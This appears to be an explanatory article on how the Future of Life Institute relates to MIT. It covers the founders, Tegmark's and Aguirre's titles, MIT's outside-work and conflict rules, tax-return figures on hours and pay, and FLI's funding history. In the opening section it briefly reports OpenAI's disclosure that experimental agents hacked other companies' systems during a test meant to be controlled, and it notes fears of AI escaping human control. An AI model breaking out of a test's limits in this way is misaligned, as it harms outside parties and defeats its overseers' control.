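# The Future of Life Institute and MIT: Shared Leadership, Affiliations and the Line Between Research and Advocacy

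## The Future of Life Institute, MIT and the founding circle of 2014

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced artificial intelligence and gives grants for work on large-scale risks from technology. Five people founded it in the Boston area in 2014. One of them, Max Tegmark, is a professor of physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a private research university in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Tegmark was FLI's president for more than ten years and now chairs its board. Another founder, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, is now its president and chief executive.

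FLI and MIT are legally separate, but people often mention them together, partly because FLI held its launch in an MIT lecture hall with MIT academics on the stage, and journalists often introduce Tegmark as an MIT professor. Some of the links between the two organisations involve authority over FLI, while others amount to little more than being in the same neighbourhood.

FLI's central worry is superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intellectual abilities across the board. The institute's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* describes a path from harms people already suffer, such as addiction, psychological damage and lost jobs, to catastrophes from superintelligent systems that nobody can control. The fear of losing control rests on the idea that an AI system may pursue its own goals. Tegmark made that point in July 2026 in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, an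 interview about OpenAI's disclosure that experimental agents had hacked into other companies' systems during a test OpenAI had meant to be controlled. He called the episode a "canary in the coal mine". Aguirre warned in Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026) that unchecked development could lead to machines running civilisation.

FLI wants companies to build safe AI tools that stay under human control, so it does not oppose AI as such. It also wants governments to hold AI firms to safety standards, as they already do with airlines and drug makers. The Future of Life Institute's *About us* describes AI, biotechnology and nuclear technology as fields that could bring great benefits or push humanity towards extinction, and gives the institute's mission as steering such technologies "away from extreme, large-scale risks and towards benefiting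 life". The similarly named Future of Life Foundation, an affiliate, shares that mission but concentrates on starting new organisations.

### Office, affiliation and endorsement

An office is a formal post with authority, such as president, chair or member of the board. Tegmark holds an office at FLI. An affiliation is the employer or institution that appears beside a person's name, in a newspaper caption or under a petition. Democracy Now! gave Tegmark's affiliation when it called him an "MIT Prof." in the headline of its interview. The description was correct, but it doesn't show what anyone else at MIT thinks about regulating OpenAI. MIT's own view would have to come from an endorsement, a statement of support that an institution makes through someone entitled to speak for it. A university's president could give one, but a professor ordinarily cannot, because a professorship carries no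 power to commit the university to a position.

So Tegmark can lead FLI and truthfully call himself an MIT professor without MIT having endorsed anything. He still connects the two organisations, because he has authority in one and a senior post at the other, and it is reasonable to ask what passes between them.

FLI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In return, it may do only limited lobbying (pressing for or against specific legislation) and may not support candidates for public office. MIT has the same status, so tax status alone does not distinguish a campaigning group from a university.

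Most tax-exempt organisations must also file a Form 990 each year with the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority. The form is public and lists the organisation's grants and its officers, with their hours and pay. The investigative newsroom ProPublica keeps a database of these returns, and its entry *Future Of Life Institute* has figures from FLI's forms for every year from 2014 to 2024. In its first year FLI took in $201,329, just enough to require the full form, since organisations with revenue below $200,000 and modest assets file a shorter version. Ten years later its revenue was $21.3 million.

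A Form 990 is better evidence of who held which office than a newspaper article or a conference programme, because an officer signs it under penalty of perjury. But it isn't perfect evidence, since the 2024 return lists both Aguirre and another founder, Meia Chita-Tegmark, as board secretary, probably by mistake.

According to the FLI FAQs, the organisation's policy team and board of directors decide its policy positions, drawing on academic research and what FLI calls community input. Donors have no say, except for Jaan Tallinn, who sits on the board. FLI describes no role for any university in these decisions, which is another sign of its separateness.

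Unlike its closest counterparts, FLI did not belong to a university. The Future of Humanity Institute was part of the University of Oxford until it closed in 2024, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is part of the University of Cambridge. Both studied threats to human survival. Anyone who knew those two centres in 2014 could easily have assumed that FLI belonged to MIT, because an MIT professor led it.

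### Five founders, one of them at MIT

Tegmark and Aguirre, both cosmologists, had already founded a nonprofit together in 2005, the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI), which funds research on the foundations of physics and cosmology. The John Templeton Foundation, a charity that seeks to reconcile science and religion, provided $6.2 million in seed money, and some physicists wondered whether Templeton's aims would influence the research. Tegmark said the money came without conditions, and Sean Carroll, a physicist and a critic of Templeton, was satisfied that FQxI was independent. FQxI, which other people now run, has made 234 grants worth $27 million since 2006, on subjects such as the nature of time and the physics of information.

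FLI later took a similar form to FQxI, a grant-making body that two professors at different universities created alongside their academic jobs and that belonged to neither employer. The two also did research together, and in 2011 they published a joint paper in *Physical Review D* on how to interpret quantum mechanics in an infinite universe. The partnership at the centre of FLI therefore came out of cosmology, and one of the two partners worked in California.

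By 2014 Tegmark had been at MIT for ten years. He grew up in Stockholm, took degrees there in economics and physics, and left Sweden in 1990. SCAI's *Max TEGMARK* (2025), a profile from an AI conference that Singapore's government hosts, lists a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, in 1994, followed by a research post in Munich and a period at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He then taught at the University of Pennsylvania before joining MIT's physics department in 2004. He was known for his work in cosmology, particularly methods for extracting precise numbers from maps of galaxies and of the radiation left over from the Big Bang.

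Max Tegmark's research turned towards machine learning only in the 2010s, after about 25 years on cosmology and quantum information. His biography on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) website now describes him as a professor "doing AI and physics research at MIT" in two research centres, the Institute for Artificial Intelligence & Fundamental Interactions and the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines. His recent safety work concerns mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find out what the internal parts of a neural network compute, and "guaranteed safe AI", which aims at systems that people can prove are safe. This shift matters for any judgement about FLI and MIT because FLI's cause and Tegmark's academic specialism, mostly different subjects when he helped to found the institute, are now nearly the same.

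Aguirre has had a similar career in physics. *Anthony Aguirre*, a profile from Silicon Flatirons, a technology-policy centre at the University of Colorado, lists a Harvard doctorate and membership of the same Princeton institute. He holds a chair in the physics of information at Santa Cruz. He also helped to create Metaculus, a website where people forecast scientific and technological events, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre*.

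The other three founders were not professors. Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype who had become a donor to research on existential risk, meaning threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He was also a founder of the Cambridge centre, and CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) named him as one of FLI's five founding members. According to an older version of Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute*, Viktoriya Krakovna was a graduate student at Harvard, and Chita-Tegmark, who is married to Tegmark, was a graduate student at Boston University. Some later accounts make the 2014 group seem more senior than it was because they describe the founders by jobs they took afterwards, such as Krakovna's as a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Chita-Tegmark's as a postdoctoral scholar at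 Tufts University.

| Founder | Work or study in 2014 | Title on FLI's 2014 tax return | Title on FLI's team page in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max Tegmark | Professor of physics, MIT | President | Founder and chair |
| Anthony Aguirre | Physicist, UC Santa Cruz | Director | President and CEO |
| Jaan Tallinn | Skype founding engineer, donor | Director | Board member |
| Viktoriya Krakovna | Graduate student, Harvard | Secretary | Board member |
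| Meia Chita-Tegmark | Graduate student, Boston University | Treasurer | Board secretary |

Tegmark was the only founder on MIT's faculty. Three of the five were at universities in or around Boston, each at a different one.

Wikipedia dates the founding to March 2014, while *Our history*, a timeline on the Future of Life Institute's website, lists the founding and the launch event together under May. Both dates could be right if the founders agreed to form the organisation in March and presented it to the public two months later. The mission statement that CSER reported that spring was to "catalyze and support research and initiatives for safeguarding life". It did not contain the word "advocate", which is central to how FLI describes itself now.

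### The launch, the advisers and the volunteers

FLI launched publicly with a panel discussion, "The Future of Technology: Benefits and Risks", at 7pm on Saturday 24 May 2014 in MIT's auditorium 10-250. Alan Alda, an actor with a second career explaining science to the public, moderated it. *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014), on FLI's own website, gives the details of the event.

Two of the five panellists were genetics professors at Harvard Medical School. George Church covered synthetic biology, and Ting Wu covered what people can learn from their own genomes. Two others came from MIT. Andrew McAfee, associate director of the MIT Center for Digital Business, discussed the economics of digital technology, both the wealth and the inequality it creates. Frank Wilczek, a physics professor who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize for work on the strong nuclear force, discussed near-term AI and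 autonomous weapons. Tallinn covered the long-term prospects of AI, including the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow.

Tegmark named no MIT department or office as host or sponsor. Universities lend their lecture halls to many groups, so the venue is weak evidence of MIT's backing. The panel is somewhat better evidence of a connection, since two MIT academics spent a Saturday evening on it, but they appeared as individuals to discuss technology.

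Outsiders sometimes blurred the distinctions between FLI and MIT and between FLI's directors and advisers. In its notice of the event, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute called the new organisation "the Future of Life Institute at MIT", a phrase that would suit a university laboratory. It also described Tallinn, Church, Alda and Wilczek as board members. The Cambridge centre said only that FLI was in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which fits the 2014 tax return better. The return lists only the five founders as officers and directors. Of the four people named in the Oxford notice, only Tallinn was on FLI's governing board, while Church, Alda and Wilczek were advisers.

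Advisers offer expertise and lend their names, while directors are legally responsible for budgets, staff and policy. FLI's scientific advisory board had 14 members by 2017, 13 men and one woman, according to the older Wikipedia article. The article names eight of them: Church, Alda, Wilczek, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the cosmologists Stephen Hawking and Saul Perlmutter, the actor Morgan Freeman, and Elon Musk, who gave FLI $10 million in 2015. Wilczek is the only MIT professor among those eight, so the full board had at least one. Other MIT academics had looser contact with FLI. For example, the biographies FLI published of attendees at one of its conferences include Erik Brynjolfsson, a professor at MIT's Sloan School of Management who directed the university's Initiative on the Digital Economy.

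Even Wilczek had ties to FLI outside MIT. He is a member of FQxI, the physics funder that Tegmark and Aguirre created. In 2014 he also wrote an article with Tegmark, Hawking and Russell for *The Huffington Post*, prompted by *Transcendence*, a film about a superintelligent machine. All three of Tegmark's co-authors served as FLI advisers. On this evidence, the early advisory board seems to have come together more through Tegmark's own connections than through MIT.

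Volunteers did the daily work at first. According to FLI's account of its early days, Krakovna coordinated them, and activity revolved around brainstorming meetings of scientists and other interested people from the Boston area, including some local advisers. The organisers saw the location as an advantage because it let them involve Harvard and MIT researchers in both brainstorming and decisions. FLI's overlap with the universities seems to have been widest in this period, but it was informal, and the researchers' university jobs did not come with posts at FLI. MIT students were very likely among the volunteers, though accounts of the period refer to "volunteers and younger scholars" from the area and give no numbers by university.

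### From president to chair

Tegmark was president of FLI for most of its history. He is listed in that role on all eleven tax returns from 2014 to 2024 in the ProPublica database. FLI also called him president in its timeline, most recently in an entry for April 2024, when he briefed members of Congress on deepfakes. In April 2025, SCAI listed him as both a professor at MIT and president of FLI.

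The Future of Life Institute's current team page, *Our people*, gives different titles, listing Aguirre as president and CEO and Tegmark as founder and chair. The page doesn't date the change, but it probably happened between October 2025 and April 2026. On 22 October 2025, an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily still called Tegmark the institute's president and Aguirre a co-founder. On 16 April 2026, FLI issued a statement titled *FLI's President and CEO on Trump's support for an AI 'kill switch'* (2026), referring to Aguirre. The April date is firm because it comes from FLI itself, but the change could have happened before the October report, since news agencies sometimes repeat outdated titles. The tax return for 2025 may narrow the range.

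The two men's duties may have changed less than their titles did. The 2022 return already listed Aguirre as executive director, a title that normally means the head of the staff, and Tegmark as "Board President", which sounds much like a chair. The titles alone don't show whether FLI gave two existing jobs more conventional names or whether some authority moved from Tegmark to Aguirre.

News reports and reference works still describe Tegmark as FLI's president, and FLI's own website is only partly updated. Aguirre's page is headed "President and CEO", but the biography below still begins by calling him executive director and secretary of the board. Articles from before the autumn of 2025 are correct to call Tegmark president. Any from after April 2026 that do so are out of date, although he does hold an office at FLI.

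### How far the leadership overlaps

FLI's five founders make up its board today. The 2020 tax return lists only three of them, Tegmark, Aguirre and Chita-Tegmark, but the next one lists Krakovna and Tallinn again, and FLI states that Tallinn has served continuously since the founding, so the 2020 return may just be incomplete. The board has hardly changed in twelve years, and Tegmark has been its only member from the MIT faculty throughout.

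Below the board, the FLI team page lists 38 people, including Aguirre, and 20 of them work on policy. The page gives FLI as the organisation for all of them. A staff member could have a part-time or honorary connection with MIT that the page omits, but there is no sign that FLI employs a group of people who also work at MIT.

The one overlap is Tegmark, who chairs FLI's board and is a member of MIT's faculty. His FLI biography lists research centres and publications but no administrative post. Nobody on FLI's board appears to govern MIT, and none of the founders sat on the board as MIT's representative. "Shared leadership" is a fair description only in the sense that a person who governs FLI works for MIT.

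The overlap is also small but has a large effect, because the one person involved has held the most senior or second most senior title at FLI for its entire existence. If five junior lecturers from a university sat on a charity's committee, the overlap would be larger, but there would be much less reason to question it.

If Tegmark's chairmanship counts as a tie between FLI and MIT, then Aguirre's role as president and chief executive counts as a tie to the University of California, Santa Cruz, where he is a professor. Since the change of titles, Aguirre has been the one in charge of FLI's staff.

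FLI's location once made its connection to MIT look closer. As late as 2022, a Vox profile of Tegmark placed FLI in Cambridge, Massachusetts, "adjacent to both MIT and Harvard", and treated the location as an advantage because it gave FLI a close view of research in AI and synthetic biology. FLI now has offices in California, Washington, London and Brussels. Its *Contact us* page lists a Californian address in Campbell, near San Jose, and a registered address in Narberth, a suburb of Philadelphia, but no office in Massachusetts.

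## Holding an MIT professorship and an FLI office: rules, hours and pay

MIT lets its professors work for outside organisations as long as they limit the time, report the work and keep it separate from their MIT research. These published rules are relevant to Tegmark's work for FLI, whose Form 990s list his hours and pay. The form has no field for university leave or a reduced university appointment, either of which could affect how the hours should be interpreted.

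MIT's provost and its vice presidents for research and for human resources announced the university's main policy to staff on 26 August 2025. In *New policy on employee conflict of commitment*, Chandrakasan, Waitz and Allen (2025) wrote that it formalized MIT's "longstanding practices" after two years of consultation. MIT's *Update History*, a log of changes to the university's rulebook, lists the policy as new in 2025. MIT reissued the accompanying guidance almost unchanged that December, and there is a further edition from March 2026 (MIT, 2026). FLI's returns stop at 2024, so all the figures for Tegmark's hours cover years before the policy.

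### How much outside work, and what counts

A professor could have a conflict of commitment without a conflict of interest, or the reverse. A conflict of commitment arises when a person owes competing duties to two employers or other bodies, often because both want the same hours. A conflict of interest arises when a private interest, usually money, might sway someone's professional judgement.

In its December guidance, MIT (2025) defines an outside professional activity as professional work for another body, "whether compensated or uncompensated", that has or appears to have a logical connection with the person's MIT duties. The definition would therefore cover the FLI presidency even in the years when Tegmark took no pay. The connection can be indirect, but a professor who studies AI safety and runs a charity that campaigns on it easily meets the test.

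MIT says faculty may spend "up to 20% of their Institutional Time" on outside work. Institutional time means the time a person generally needs to do the MIT job. MIT does not set this time in hours or ask faculty to report the hours or days they spend on outside work. The allowance comes to one day in a five-day week, but many professors also work evenings and weekends. It would be 8 hours for a 40-hour week and 12 hours for a 60-hour week.

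The guidance is also unclear about free time. One passage requires outside work to "take place within the Permitted Time", which is the 20% share of MIT time, while another requires it to happen "outside your MIT Institutional Time". Both can't be literally true, because the permitted share is part of institutional time. A professor who gives every Saturday and Sunday to a charity would use 16 hours of the allowance under the first wording but possibly none under the second. The first fits the rest of the guidance better, since MIT's first example of a conflict of commitment is excessive time on personal consulting. Exceeding the limit is not automatically an offence, though. MIT tells people who go over it, or expect to, to inform their supervisor and update their disclosure.

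MIT also wants outside work to be "separate and distinct" from a person's university research, with different objectives, deliverables and technical scope. In its example, a researcher who studies one drug-delivery pathway at MIT should consult on entirely different ones, which suggests that MIT mainly had companies and patents in mind. FLI's cause and Tegmark's research now concern nearly the same subject, but campaigning for a law and studying a neural network's internal parts have different products, so they would probably count as separate. A grant programme for AI safety research is a harder case because its goals can coincide with those of a laboratory. MIT also advises faculty to avoid involving their current students and staff in outside work.

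### Titles, boards and approvals

The strictest rule, in MIT's *Key Policy Guidelines*, is that people with full-time appointments "must not assume or appear to assume operational or management roles" under titles such as chief executive or president. The rule applies "regardless of the organization type (for-profit, foundation, etc.)", so it covers charities. MIT reasons that these titles imply heavy responsibilities that could conflict, or appear to conflict, with full-time service to the university. A professor on sabbatical or professional leave may take such a title but must give it up when the leave ends.

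Tegmark was FLI's president throughout the years its returns cover, and the 2024 return also lists him as principal officer, according to Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' tax data. A full-time professor who took such a post today without leave would appear to break the rule. That doesn't show that Tegmark broke a rule in those years, because the guidance containing the ban dates from August 2025 (MIT, 2025), and Chandrakasan and colleagues did not specify which of its provisions were already MIT practice. The returns also don't show what kind of MIT appointment he had.

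Tegmark now chairs FLI's board. "Chair" is not among the titles MIT lists, although "or similar" could arguably cover a chair who manages an organisation day to day. MIT plainly expects faculty to sit on boards, because it tells those who do to recuse themselves from decisions that affect MIT. At FLI, those decisions would include a vote on a grant to an MIT laboratory.

FLI's change of president probably came after MIT announced its policy, but that does not show that the policy caused it. Tegmark had handed a presidency to Aguirre before, at the affiliated Future of Life Foundation. The foundation's 2022 return, also on Siviq, lists Tegmark as president until 30 October of that year and Aguirre from then on, almost three years before the MIT policy.

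Academic posts at other institutions need written approval. The professor asks the dean, who asks the provost's office and the vice president for research. For other outside work, MIT expects a review beforehand, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The professor fills in a questionnaire describing the work.
2. The head of the department or laboratory reviews it, and the dean or the conflict-of-interest office joins in where necessary.
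3. The professor may attach a standard rider to the outside contract. MIT strongly encourages this but doesn't require it.
4. Within 30 days of starting, the professor discloses the work in an online system called MyCOI-OPA+.
5. The professor updates or confirms the disclosure at least once a year, including during sabbaticals.

MIT does not review or negotiate a professor's contract for outside work, but it can prohibit the work or order the professor to stop. Penalties for breaking the policy range from a warning to dismissal. MIT says it disbanded its faculty committee on outside professional activities in 2015 and removed it from the relevant policies. Department heads and administrators now make most of these judgements. Their records are internal, so FLI's tax returns are the main public evidence of Tegmark's outside hours.

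MIT treats nonprofits and companies alike in all these rules. That makes sense for rules about time, since a day spent working for either is a day away from the university.

### Conflicts of interest in research

MIT treats companies separately when faculty have an ownership stake in them. Its *4.4 Conflict of Interest* (2024) requires staff "to avoid ethical, legal, financial, or other conflicts of interest" and faculty to report possible conflicts to their department heads. The detailed provisions mostly concern licences, shares and start-ups. Under one, faculty have a conflict if they "accept research sponsorship from a company" in which they hold a significant financial interest, because the results could change their personal wealth.

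That provision does not fit a nonprofit funder neatly, because nobody owns shares in a charity. But a professor who drew a salary from a charity that also funded their laboratory would face a similar problem, since displeasing the charity could put both the salary and the funding at risk. FLI-linked funding of Tegmark's laboratory therefore matters here, as well as his pay.

MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) tells researchers who are unsure about a case to consult their department head and the university's conflict of interest officer. MIT adds up the pay, travel and equity a researcher receives from "a single entity", a phrase that is not limited to companies and does not exempt charities.

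Under MIT's *Disclosure Requirements*, researchers must report significant financial interests, explain how these relate to their MIT duties, and describe the outside body's business and their role in it. They generally have 90 days to report a new interest after acquiring it. Researchers funded by the US Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health, or by some other federal funders have 30 days. Anyone joining a project already under way must disclose before starting work on it, and everyone must update their disclosures at least every 12 months.

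The conflict of interest officer then checks whether the interest has a bearing on the research. In complex cases, a department head, a dean or another senior administrator may do this, according to an MIT glossary. For Public Health Service projects, the university has 60 days to decide whether there is a conflict and, if so, to put a management plan in place. It then has another 60 days to inform the funder. The reporting threshold for these projects is $5,000. In MIT's example, a researcher who earns $3,000 a year consulting for a company and also accepts a $2,500 trip must report both, because together they exceed the threshold. Tegmark's pay since 2022 would be far above that figure, although his research may come under other funders' rules.

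A conflict in this sense is not misconduct. MIT aims to manage conflicts "whenever possible" so that the research can generally go ahead.

### Using MIT's name

By default, MIT treats a professor's outside work as creating no relationship between the university and the other organisation. The professor may still use MIT's name for "identification of the individual by their affiliation", as in the guidelines' example, "Jane Smith, Professor of Biology, Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Tegmark may therefore identify himself as an MIT professor when he speaks for FLI.

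The outside organisation has less freedom. MIT (2025) forbids it to imply an affiliation with the university or to "use MIT's name or logo in its content or on its website". Taken literally, that would rule out even Tegmark's biography on FLI's website, which mentions his research at MIT. Given the Jane Smith example, the rule is more likely aimed at organisations that claim their own affiliation with MIT. On that reading, FLI could describe its chair as an MIT professor but not itself as "the Future of Life Institute at MIT", the phrase Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute used in 2014.

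Professors may answer the occasional outside email on an MIT laptop, but they may not run an outside organisation's business, marketing or fundraising from an MIT email address or phone number. They also may not use MIT letterhead for outside work. On a help page for its online-learning site, MIT bars promotional uses that give "the appearance or impression of a relationship with or endorsement by MIT".

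In its authorship guidelines, MIT warns that listing the university as an affiliation on an article, report or white paper "signals that the work is connected to MIT research or activities". Yet publications from outside work are not MIT research, and MIT does not treat the opinions in them as its own. A professor who writes a policy paper for a charity can therefore give an accurate MIT job title and still lead readers to think the paper is connected to MIT research. MIT's remedy is a disclaimer stating that the paper is distinct from the author's MIT research.

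### Tegmark's hours and pay

Tegmark took no pay from FLI from 2014 to 2021, according to the tax returns in ProPublica's database. FLI reported no salaries for anybody until 2021, the year it received $670.5 million in contributions. It paid Tegmark $466,421 in 2022 and nothing in 2023 or 2024, but its returns show that he received $409,755 and $457,840 in those two years from related organisations. His pay from all of these sources over the three years comes to $1,334,016.

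The forms also have a field for each officer's average weekly hours. Siviq's page for the name Max Tegmark lists hours for the Future of Life Institute and five other organisations. Siviq matches people by name alone, so the page could combine different people, but the FLI match is safe because the titles and pay agree with ProPublica's figures. The 16 hours for 2024 come from that year's return data.

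| Tax year | Tegmark's weekly hours at FLI | Pay from FLI | Pay from related organisations | Length of MIT week of which those hours are 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014–2018 | 10 | $0 | $0 | 50 hours |
| 2019–2020 | 5 | $0 | $0 | 25 hours |
| 2021 | 15 | $0 | $0 | 75 hours |
| 2022 | 33 | $466,421 | $0 | 165 hours |
| 2023 | 33 | $0 | $409,755 | 165 hours |
| 2024 | 16 | $0 | $457,840 | 80 hours |

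These hours are FLI's own estimates. The same round number appears five years in a row, which suggests that it didn't come from timesheets. But FLI sends each return to its board members before filing, so Tegmark and his colleagues could have corrected a figure that was badly wrong.

The table of officers' pay on Form 990 has a column for pay from related organisations but no space for the payer's name. Related organisations are those linked to the filer by control or support, so an ordinary MIT salary would not belong in that column. In 2024, FLI also answered "no" to the question of whether any unrelated organisation had paid a listed person for work done for FLI.

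The Future of Life Foundation is a related organisation. In its 2024 return, available on Siviq, FLI says its mission is to support the foundation and reports that $21.05 million of its $21.14 million in contributions came from related organisations. These details do not show who paid Tegmark.

Siviq's page also lists the $457,840 in the row for another charity, the Beneficial AI Foundation, but the figure is under "Benefits" and the foundation's "Compensation" figure is zero. In the 2022 rows, FLI's payment of $466,421 likewise appears a second time, under "Benefits" for the Lightcone Foundation. The column evidently includes money from other organisations, so it doesn't show who paid him in 2024.

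### Sixteen hours against a fifth of the week

If a full-time MIT week is 40 hours, 20% is 8 hours, so Tegmark's 16 hours a week at FLI in 2024 were twice the allowance. A 60-hour week would allow 12 hours, and it would take an 80-hour week to allow 16. For his 33 hours a week in 2022 and 2023 to fit within the limit, his MIT week would have to be 165 hours long, out of the 168 hours in a week.

The limit covers all outside work combined, so Tegmark's 2024 total may be somewhat higher. That year's return lists two entries for weekly hours at related organisations, 2 and 3, but the data on Siviq don't show which officers they belong to. If one of them is Tegmark's, his total was 18 or 19 hours a week.

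The workload itself is plausible, since a 40-hour job and a 16-hour one make a 56-hour week, which plenty of professors and executives work. It is less clear whether it fits MIT's limit, but it might for several reasons. Tegmark could have been on leave for part of the year or had a reduced appointment. MIT could have known about the extra hours and accepted them, since its guidance provides for people who exceed the limit. Or MIT might not count work that faculty do in their free time.

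A yearly average also doesn't show how the hours were spread over the year. A professor who worked for a charity 8 hours a week for 39 weeks and 40 hours a week for the other 13 would average 16 hours a week. The terms of the appointment would determine whether MIT counted those 13 weeks against the limit.

The returns would look the same in each of these cases, and they all predate the 2025 policy. Chandrakasan and colleagues wrote that the policy did not extend permitted time to any new type of appointment, so professors already had it. Still, applying today's wording to 2022 gives only a rough comparison. The hours are a fair reason to ask MIT and Tegmark, who would know the terms, but they are not evidence that he broke a rule.

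### Aguirre's two posts

Anthony Aguirre's case is similar, and more striking on hours alone. FLI's 2024 return lists him as working 38 hours a week as executive director, which Siviq classes as full-time. Adding a full-time professorship at Santa Cruz would bring his week to nearly 80 hours.

Aguirre is subject to Santa Cruz's rules rather than MIT's. FLI's return would not show whether he had leave or a reduced appointment there, just as it would not show similar terms for Tegmark at MIT. If hours measure a university's tie to FLI, Santa Cruz's tie is stronger than MIT's. A simpler explanation is that FLI grew into a large part of both men's working lives.

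Aguirre's pay is easier to follow than Tegmark's because all of it came from FLI. He received $62,118 in 2021 and $391,144 in 2022, according to ProPublica. In 2024 he received $513,622, of which $474,839 was salary and $38,783 was other compensation. According to Siviq, FLI's top officer pay is higher than that of 91% of similar nonprofits. The two men's pay in 2024 was of the same order, although Aguirre's reported hours at FLI were more than double Tegmark's. The comparison is limited because the return doesn't show what work the related organisation was paying Tegmark for.

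### FLI's own safeguards

FLI has a conflict-of-interest policy. For 2024, it reported that all board members and officers filed annual disclosure statements, that the entire board reviewed them, and that "no conflicts of interest were identified". It also answered "no" to questions about loans to insiders, grants to them or their families, and business dealings with them. These checks are sensible, but the five founders were reviewing each other's disclosures.

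Of the eleven returns, ProPublica marks only the 2022 one as reporting conflict-of-interest transactions, and the label does not describe them. Charities must report a wide range of dealings under this heading, including some pay to officers' relatives, so the mark does not mean that anyone acted improperly.

In its 2024 return, FLI discloses the marriage of Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark without naming them: "Board president and treasurer have a family relationship." The Future of Life Foundation's 2022 return, on Siviq, names them and says they are married. FLI's wording suggests that Chita-Tegmark was treasurer in 2024, not a second board secretary. The couple hold two of the board's five votes. FLI paid Chita-Tegmark $91,827 in 2022, $27,077 in 2023 and nothing in 2024, when the return lists her as working 5 hours a week.

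FLI says a subcommittee of independent board members sets pay, considering comparable jobs at US nonprofits of similar size and what people earned in previous jobs. The 2024 return lists two of the five voting members as independent but doesn't name them. They are probably Tallinn and Krakovna, who each worked an hour a week without pay and had no family tie to a paid officer. This arrangement keeps Aguirre from setting his own salary and Tegmark's wife from helping to set Tegmark's. It also leaves those decisions to two people who have worked with Aguirre and Tegmark since 2014.

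Whether a board member counts as independent on a Form 990 depends mostly on financial ties. The Future of Life Foundation counted all four of its board members as independent in 2022, including Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark, who are married. It also reported that the four received no pay from related organisations, although it listed FLI as a related organisation and FLI paid Tegmark, Chita-Tegmark and Aguirre that year. The foundation was new and may have counted only part of the year, or the form may contain a mistake.

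FLI describes how it sets the salaries it pays directly, but since 2023 a related organisation has paid Tegmark. FLI does not explain in its return who at that organisation decided the amount, or whether they followed the same procedure.

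## How the institute moved from funding research to campaigning

In 2015, as president of FLI, Max Tegmark ran a competition in which academics applied for research money. By 2026, as chair, he was speaking for an organisation that buys advertising aimed at voters, employs government-affairs staff and builds coalitions with trade unions and churches. FLI still gives away more money than it spends on campaigns, but its campaigning has grown a great deal, and most of that growth came after a single gift in 2021.

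### Musk's money and the first grants

A $10 million gift from Elon Musk paid for FLI's first research grants. FLI's web page *Finances* calls this the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety. *AI grant results* (Tegmark, 2015) reports about 300 applications requesting about $100 million in total. Expert reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals by 17 May. On 1 July FLI announced 37 awards worth about $7 million in total, which funded about one applicant in eight at an average of just under $190,000.

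Musk's money probably reached FLI over several years. FLI received only $2.1 million from all donors in 2015, according to its tax returns on ProPublica, and the total it had received since its founding did not pass $10 million until 2018. The public part of a Form 990 doesn't name donors, so some of the money could also have gone to researchers by another route.

FLI stayed small throughout this period. It spent $11.1 million in the six years from 2015 to 2020, less than $2 million a year.

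Even then, FLI did more than fund research. It circulated open letters and developed the Asilomar AI principles, a set of guidelines from a 2017 conference. But it lacked the money to campaign on any scale. Its income in 2020 was $482,479.

### Buterin's gift of Shiba Inu coins

Vitalik Buterin, a programmer, co-founded Ethereum, one of the largest cryptocurrency networks. In August 2020 the anonymous creator of Shiba Inu (SHIB), a cryptocurrency that began as a joke, gave him half of all the coins. The creator reasoned that the currency would "grow and survive" as long as Buterin didn't sell (quoted in Fortune, 2021). The gift was also good publicity, because promoters could tell buyers that Buterin owned half the supply.

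The price then soared until Buterin's coins were worth more than $1 billion on paper. According to his account, summarised in CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*, he expected the bubble to burst, so he hurried to exchange some of the SHIB for ether, Ethereum's currency, and donated the proceeds to several causes. He says he gave half of the remaining SHIB to CryptoRelief, a medical relief effort in India, and the other half to FLI.

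The value of such a gift was hard to estimate because few people were trading SHIB and any large sale would push the price down. When Buterin's donations became public in May 2021, the price fell by 33%, according to Fortune. In a post quoted in Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?*, Buterin recalled expecting FLI to get between $10 million and $25 million for its share. He says FLI raised about $500 million.

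FLI's tax returns roughly support him. FLI recorded $670.5 million in contributions for 2021, presumably almost all from him, since charities generally record donated assets at their market value on the day they receive them. It then reported a $123.6 million loss on asset sales that year. That leaves about $547 million, which is closer to what FLI could spend than the coins' paper value was.

FLI's net assets grew from $2.4 million at the end of 2020 to $537.1 million at the end of 2021. FLI calls the gift from Buterin, its largest donor by far, "unconditional" and says he has no formal or informal role in its decisions.

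### Where the $373 million went

A year later FLI had almost none of that money left. Its *Statements of Financial Position* show net assets of $11.6 million at the end of 2022. FLI had lost $150.8 million on its investments that year and recorded $372.7 million in grants to charitable organisations.

At least half of those grants went to FLI's own sister organisations. Kindora, a website that helps charities find funders, lists grants from FLI's returns, including $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25.0 million to establish and fund the Future of Life Foundation. Kindora wrongly dates both grants to 2025. The Future of Life Foundation reported $25,025,000 in contributions for 2022, according to Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, and Siviq lists revenue of $163.3 million for Lightcone in the same year.

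The two transfers total $187.6 million. Even if every grant of uncertain date on Kindora's list were from 2022, about $165 million would still have no named recipient. The list may be incomplete. All the recipients on it are in the United States, and charities report foreign grants on a separate schedule of the Form 990, so some of the money could have gone abroad.

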